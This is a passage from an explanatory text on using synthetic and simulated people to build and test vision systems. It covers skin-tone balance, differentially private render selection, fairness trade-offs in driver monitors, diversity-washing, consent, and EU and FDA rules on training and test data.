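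A team can then discard pictures that change too much. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *IrisMix* with a dataset of faces wearing make-up. They removed the make-up with an image editor, then dropped pairs that failed a skin-tone check. But if 70 percent of dark-skinned faces and 30 percent of light-skinned ones fail, an evenly balanced set becomes 30 percent dark-skinned. It may be safer to let the generator alter only the hair, clothes and background. This restriction is close to essential for heart-rate sensing, because redrawing each frame separately can destroy the pulse signal, as the race-changing program described earlier did.

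### Using private photographs to select renders

Real photographs can also help a team choose its renders without entering the training set. Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, adapted an existing method for this by using simulators in place of foundation models. The program

1. renders people with random settings;
2. finds the render most similar to each private photograph and gives that render one vote;
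3. adds random noise to the vote counts;
4. picks renders according to the noisy counts, makes variations of them by slightly changing their settings, and repeats the process.

If the simulator's code isn't available, the program can choose from a published set of renders and use similar pictures as the variations.

The noise provides differential privacy, a limit on how much any one photograph can affect the result:

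P(result with the photograph) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here δ is a very small number, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including a photograph can multiply the probability of a result by about 2.7. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak.

Lin and colleagues treated CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as private data and used it to select rendered faces from DigiFace-1M. They trained a gender classifier on the selected faces and tested it on real ones. At ε = 1, the classifier was 80.0 percent accurate, compared with at most 61.4 percent using unselected renders and 70.5 percent when the same method used a foundation model instead of the simulator. The latter comparison somewhat favored the simulator, because the foundation model was trained on general pictures and seldom generated faces. A method that trains its own generator reached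 90.8 percent.

In another test, the program combined the two sources, starting with crude cartoon avatars and refining them with the foundation model. At ε = 10, accuracy was 78.1 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for the avatars alone and 74.2 percent for the foundation model alone.

This method could work against balance, because the votes reproduce the mix of people in the private photographs. Noise also distorts the results more for rare groups. Suppose a good render of a light-skinned person gets 10 votes, a good render of a dark-skinned person gets 2, and the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 5. A render that resembles nobody would beat the light-skinned render about 8 percent of the time and the dark-skinned render about 39 percent of the time. A separate quota for each skin class would fix the totals, but the choice of renders within a small class would still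 be noisy.

The votes also depend on how similarity is measured. Lin and colleagues used a network trained to recognise ordinary objects, which is unlikely to detect a pulse. For heart-rate sensing, the program would need a measure that compares pulse signals as well as faces.

### When one group's gain costs everyone else

Suppose a new training set raises the share of dangerous episodes that a driver monitor detects by 3 points for a group that makes up 10 percent of users, and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. The average changes by

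0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 points

If each user is equally likely to have such an episode, then for every 100,000 episodes the monitor detects 300 more in the group and 900 fewer among everyone else.

The first reason to accept the change is that the risks were so unequal. If the old monitor missed 20 percent of episodes in the group and 5 percent elsewhere, an episode in the group was four times as likely to be missed, though the product was supposed to protect everyone equally. With the change, each member of the group gains three times as much as anyone else loses. A team that looked only at the average would reject any improvement for this group if everyone else lost more than a ninth as much per person, so it would nearly always decide against small groups.

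The argument against the new monitor is that it misses 600 more episodes, some of which could injure or kill passengers or pedestrians from any group. To prefer it on these numbers alone, the team would have to treat a missed episode in the group as more than three times as bad as one elsewhere. That is hard to justify to someone hurt just as badly in one of the other episodes.

The objection is stronger here than it would be for a photo-sorting app, where the extra errors would be minor. But it doesn't justify keeping the old monitor. A miss rate of 20 percent may be unacceptable whatever the average, and a team rarely has to choose between only two monitors. A better camera, an extra infrared lamp or a larger network might help the group without making the monitor worse for others. A team could set a maximum miss rate for every group and reject both monitors until one meets it.

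The team also has to know whether the 3-point gain is real. If it tests each monitor on a different set of 200 episodes from the group, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The team could then impose a loss on most users without helping the group.

### Diversity for show

Whitney and Norman (2024) argue in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data can create false confidence. One form is diversity-washing, their term for when a company adds synthetic people from missing groups to its dataset and calls the dataset diverse without establishing that its system works for those groups. Their example is a set of synthetic faces made to evaluate face recognition.

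ControlFace10k, a dataset in the review by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, illustrates the danger. It has about 10,000 pictures of 3,300 synthetic people and was designed to reduce demographic bias in tests of face recognition. The average similarity score was 0.667 for two pictures of the same person and 0.624 for pictures of different people. A recognition program that treated false matches and missed matches equally was wrong about 41 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A buyer can therefore learn little from the range of groups in such a dataset about how well a system recognises them.

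Whitney and Norman's second concern is consent. The United States Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies that obtained data improperly to delete both the data and the models built with it. If a company trains a generator on such data and then trains its product on the generator's pictures, the link between the product and the people in the original data becomes harder to trace. People also lose influence over systems that affect them when the training data no longer depicts them directly.

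One reply is that anyone can check whether the diversity is superficial by measuring a model's error rate for each subgroup on real people. If training on simulated people lowers a high error rate, the data is useful whatever the company's motives. Synthetic data can also spare members of small groups from repeated requests to be scanned and filmed.

The consent objection applies less to some simulators than to most generators. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, DigiFace-1M relies on scans of 511 people who consented, while CASIA-WebFace contains 494,414 images collected without consent. Passing renders through a generator weakens that advantage. Digi2Real, for example, refines the DigiFace-1M faces with Arc2Face, which was trained on a very large collection of web photographs. Even with a simulator, people who agreed to a scan for one purpose may not have agreed to every later use.

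### Legal and regulatory demands

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

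Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows providers to exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively. This gives providers a reason to try simulated people first and to record where simulation fails. The Act doesn't ban synthetic data or accept it as proof of fairness.

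In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a, extending it to more systems, and delaying the rules for high-risk AI, so providers need to check the current text and dates. As adopted, Article 10 covers many medical devices, such as a skin-diagnosis program that needs outside assessment. It doesn't apply directly to driver monitors in cars, which come under separate vehicle rules, but the Commission must take Article 10's requirements into account when writing those rules.

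The US FDA's recommendations on skin tone are clearest for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 percent if that was more. A January 2025 draft recommended testing at least 150 people and using both the Monk scale and ITA to assess skin tone. Another draft from that month, on devices that use AI, recommended testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups.

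The FDA issued guidance in 2023 on how to judge whether a computer simulation is credible enough to support an application. The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on how much a decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes purely data-driven ones, such as machine learning models. A layered skin model like S-SYNTH fits that scope better than a text-to-image generator does. FDA researchers developed S-SYNTH, but that doesn't mean the agency accepts its images as a substitute for patients.

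### Why real people remain necessary

If a team trains and tests a monitor with the same simulator, a flaw in the simulator can affect both stages and go unnoticed. A heart-rate model could learn from avatars whose pulse is too strong in dark skin, then pass a test on avatars with the same flaw. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that a model trained on SynFace, an early set of generated faces, reached 99.98 percent accuracy on a synthetic test from the same study. A later reproduction reached 84.07 percent on LFW, the real test that the synthetic one imitated. Their review concludes that synthetic tests shouldn't yet replace the established real ones.

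A simulator also tests only what its makers thought to include. It won't reveal that a monitor fails on people with drooping eyelids if none of the simulated faces have them. Even a simulator that gets the direction of a gap right, as S-SYNTH did, may get its size wrong.

Testing on real people requires many participants. If a monitor works for all of 300 randomly chosen people in a group, the team can be about 95 percent confident that it fails for fewer than 1 percent of that group. Testing six skin types this way would take 1,800 people, and covering all 1,440 combinations of skin, light, age, gender and head position from the earlier example would take 432,000 tests. The team could instead use the simulator to find the combinations where the monitor does worst, recruit people for those, and test a random selection of the others to catch failures the simulator missed.
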